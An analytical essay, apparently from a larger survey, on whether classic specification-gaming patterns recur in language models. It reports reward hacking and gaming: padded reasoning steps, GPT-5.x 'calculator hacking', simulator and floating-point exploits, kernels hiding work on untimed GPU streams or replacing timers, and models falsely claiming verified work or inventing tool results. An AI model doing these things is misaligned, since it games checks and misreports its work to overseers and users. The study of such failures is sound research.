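In the training it describes, the reward model scored steps that looked like thinking much higher than others. Training made these steps more likely and incorrect solution steps less likely, until the model thought about problems without solving them. Adding another thinking step avoided the risk of a low score that came with attempting an answer. This also partly resembles Composer's evasion.

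The proposed remedy is to credit each step with the smallest reward from that point on:

*G*ₜ = min(*r*ₜ, *r*ₜ₊₁, …, *r*ₙ).

Ten thinking steps worth 0.3 each total 3 when their values are summed. When the total is the minimum value instead, it is 0.3, the same as for a single step, so repeating steps doesn't raise it.

In the same research, the model learned the opposite exploit, squeezing its solution into one step, when the baseline (the average that training subtracts from the rewards) was unsuitable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that other studies found both kinds. Models added many correct but unnecessary steps, or used very few, and their answers were no more accurate. A rising reward without better answers is a fairly good warning sign, but noticing it requires checking the answers.

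Padding a solution doesn't quite match the boat's loop because the growing text never returns to an earlier state, though a lenient reader could ignore the length and count it as a loop. The Qwen2.5 models that went back and forth in Boat Race are a clearer match because they did return to earlier states.

In production, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". Training appears to have rewarded superficial use of web tools, whether or not the model looked anything up.

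OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior under a different label, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests another explanation. If the model gained by avoiding a requirement to cite sources, calculator hacking is closer to Composer's questions than to the boat. Williams and colleagues define the behavior but don't describe the reward behind it, so it's unclear which explanation is right. Even under the first explanation, the behavior isn't a loop. One needless call would be enough, and OpenAI doesn't report that a second call earned more or that the model kept making them.

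OpenAI's attempt to forecast calculator hacking shows that even a known exploit can be hard to track. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns. Williams and colleagues predicted from their simulation that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2. Their forecast was off by a factor of about 21, whereas a forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

The system card, published on March 5, had included the behavior in its pre-release checks. It stated that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misaligned behavior, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking is probably not in one of those categories, so the statement could be accurate despite the tripling, but it gave readers little warning of the increase.

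Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the causes, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, which removes any difference in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest remaining error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect that the sampling software was the main problem and say they have since fixed it. Exploits that misuse a tool may be especially sensitive to differences between the simulation and the product, because a small change in how the tool works could remove the opportunity.

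OpenAI ran the audit after GPT-5.1's release, so the claim that it would have caught calculator hacking beforehand is retrospective. In its summary of the research, OpenAI makes the stronger, inaccurate claim that the method "was able to surface" the behavior before release.

GPT-5.1 was also an easy test because its calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behavior in any release OpenAI studied. At the rate simulated for GPT-5.4, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain three or four cases, well short of the ten cases at which OpenAI assumes its audit will succeed. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, a simulation of that size could easily have missed it.

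Product training may contain other rewards for activity. Composer 2 receives extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor monitors training for unusual behavior, and saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool but the terminal. Cursor doesn't connect either behavior with a particular reward, so neither can count as a match.

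Reward loops have recurred in training experiments and remain untested in production.

### Simulators and arithmetic

Krakovna and colleagues describe a classical example in which a simulated robot meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that such cases matter outside simulators too, because the underlying fault is a designer's wrong assumption about how the setting works. A language model that repairs ordinary software has no physics engine to exploit, but scientists now use language models to write designs that a simulator scores, and those models have ample opportunity to exploit the simulator.

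*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search for better arrangements of solar panels using a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA's language model reads a program that generates a design, along with the design's score, and writes a modified program. The search then builds on the results. The score was the energy the panels would collect on one June day in Boston. A simulator calculated it by tracing the sunlight at six-minute intervals and checking which panels shaded which.

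The first search produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung unsupported in the air, so that light could pass underneath. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a fix. The new check starts from the panels that touch the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. If any panel remains unconnected, the design gets a heavy penalty.

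ERA then produced designs with slivers less than a millimeter across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator's floating-point arithmetic failed to register such tiny gaps as boundaries, so light passed through solid panels and several panels collected the same light. Brenner and colleagues added further constraints and searched again. The best valid design with the same panel area as an open cube designed earlier by humans collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

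Only the slivers strictly match the classical bugs. They exploit the same kind of flaw as the overflow in Feldt's aircraft controllers: at extreme sizes, the arithmetic stops describing the physics, and the score goes up. With the floating panels, the simulator's optics could be perfectly correct, because the simulator had no requirement that panels be supported. The prompt rules that Brenner and colleagues print cover the format and the outer dimensions of the design.

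This may not be language-model behavior. Brenner and colleagues don't describe training the model on the score. The search favored high-scoring programs, much as evolution favored high-scoring creatures, with the language model taking the place of random mutation. The exploit counts as a recurrence because a language model wrote the programs that contained it, but it is better evidence about searching against a simulator than about what language models are inclined to do.

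A system that works in a similar way ran into the same trouble in pure mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. Some problems impose a condition everywhere, for example that a function must never be negative, while the checker tests only selected points. The search found solutions that exploited this difference. To see how, suppose (this example is invented) that the checker tests *x* = 0, *h*, 2*h* and so on. The function

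*f*(*x*) = −sin²(π*x*/*h*)

equals zero at every one of those points, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between.

Programs for graphics processors, known as kernels, offer another opportunity for this kind of exploit, because developers reward them for speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing fast kernels, rejected 589 agent submissions (14.5% of the total) as exploits. The largest group was 259 submissions in which the agent did the arithmetic at lower precision than the task required, then converted the result back. This also relies on the limits of arithmetic, since a checker has to tolerate small rounding errors and the less precise calculation stays within that tolerance. But the match is looser than with the slivers, because the answer is nearly right and engineers lower the precision on purpose when an application allows it.

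Language models usually don't control the body in simulated robotics, where this pattern should be most likely to appear. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes systems such as Eureka, whose language model writes 16 candidate reward functions in each round. A separate controller then trains on each candidate in a simulator. If that controller exploited a bug in the physics, it would be a classical case with a reward written by a language model. No one has tested whether a language model trained to move a simulated body directly would slide along on its hooked legs.

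In the same work, GPT-4.1 judged how well trained behavior followed the instructions on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids. A version of Eureka that received only statistics about the reward scored 0.47, while a newer system that also analyzed what the behavior looked like scored 0.70. The two systems may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the old advice from digital evolution to look at what the simulated creatures are doing.

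Simulator exploits have been published without much difficulty. Brenner and colleagues treated theirs as obstacles to a scientific result and described how they removed them. Such exploits are harder to get onto a list, because someone collecting exploits by language models has no particular reason to read a paper about solar panels. That may be why this pattern seemed to be missing.

### Out of the observer's sight

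OpenAI's robot hand hovered between the camera and the object, so it looked to the people rating the clips as if it were grasping the object. In language models, false reports of success seem to be the natural counterpart. Forkast, a news site, cites a case from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model updated a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

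Related behavior is common enough to measure. In the real conversations that Williams and colleagues examined, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have done work in 259.1 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 390. It misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000, up from 65.0 for GPT-5.2. The forecasting method that failed on calculator hacking came close here, with a prediction of 198.2. A person who reads only the reply often can't tell whether the model ran the tool or what the tool returned.

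These cases do not meet a strict reading of the rule. None of the accounts shows that an evaluator rewarded a false claim because the real work was out of view. A model might instead report success because it did not check its work, or because most reports in its training text describe success.

An OpenAI experiment partly fills this gap. OpenAI trained a model on invented documents about agents that faced a blocked task. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost, and others described one that rewarded an honest admission of failure. In later tests, the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. A belief that the grader rewards finishing at any cost could plausibly lead a model to make false reports, but the researchers instilled that belief through the documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training teaches it too.

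The best match comes from *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model to write fast kernels, with speed as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, but the benchmark's timer didn't cover all of them. The model learned to create extra streams and place work there, where the timer didn't measure it. This happened in 82 of 250 kernels. The apparent speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster than before.

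The timer worked as designed but measured only part of the processor's work. The model moved the decisive part to a stream the timer didn't measure, and training rewarded the result, as it had with the hand. A benchmark can prevent this by making its timer wait for every stream.

Other kernel exploits belong in a different category, even though they also make code appear faster than it is. *SOL-ExecBench* found 100 submissions that hid work on extra streams and 134 that replaced the timing functions with ones that returned false times. Replacing the timing functions is tampering, like rewriting a test. METR's kernel example, in which o3 switched off the scorer's synchronization, also involved tampering.

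A third set of kernel exploits may also match the hand. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six hacks from training GPT-5 to write kernels, one of the few such lists published from the training of a frontier model. In one hack, the code passed a standard routine's output through a custom kernel that did nothing. In another, it ran a kernel and ignored the result. Such code appears to use a custom kernel, but the standard routine computes the result. If the reward relied on that appearance, the hacks worked in much the same way as the hand that fooled the raters.

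Making a stopwatch record a false time is a good match for deceiving a person under the rule, which compares mechanisms. Some readers will still find it a poor substitute, and the match can't show how readily a model would mislead people. Models have many opportunities to do so, because someone who rates a model's answers usually sees the answer and little of the work behind it.

These exploits are hard to notice, as one would expect, because they work by staying out of view. Li and colleagues warn that finding hacks like those they describe often takes careful human inspection. Publishing them is easier, as with leaked git histories, because other developers use the same public benchmark.

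### The verdicts

None of the four patterns can be rated "probably absent". That rating would require both a count of the runs in which the exploit was available and a review that found no cases and had a known sensitivity (the share of real cases it would catch). Nobody has published both for any of the four patterns.

| Pattern | Best counterpart | Weakest link in the chain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
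| Avoiding a loss by not playing | Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions | Notice: one question looks reasonable, and only the trend gives it away | Recurred |
| Reward loop | Qwen2.5 models trained on Boat Race, with padded reasoning as a near match | Opportunity: the best-described coding runs pay once, at the end | Recurred in experiments, untested in production |
| Simulator and numerical bugs | Solar-panel slivers too small for the simulator to register | Listing: the cases appear in papers about other subjects | Recurred in program search, untested for models that control simulated bodies |
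| Fooling the observer | Work hidden from a timer on extra streams | Notice: finding it can take an expert who reads the code | Recurred against automated measurement; false reports to users are not yet a strict match |
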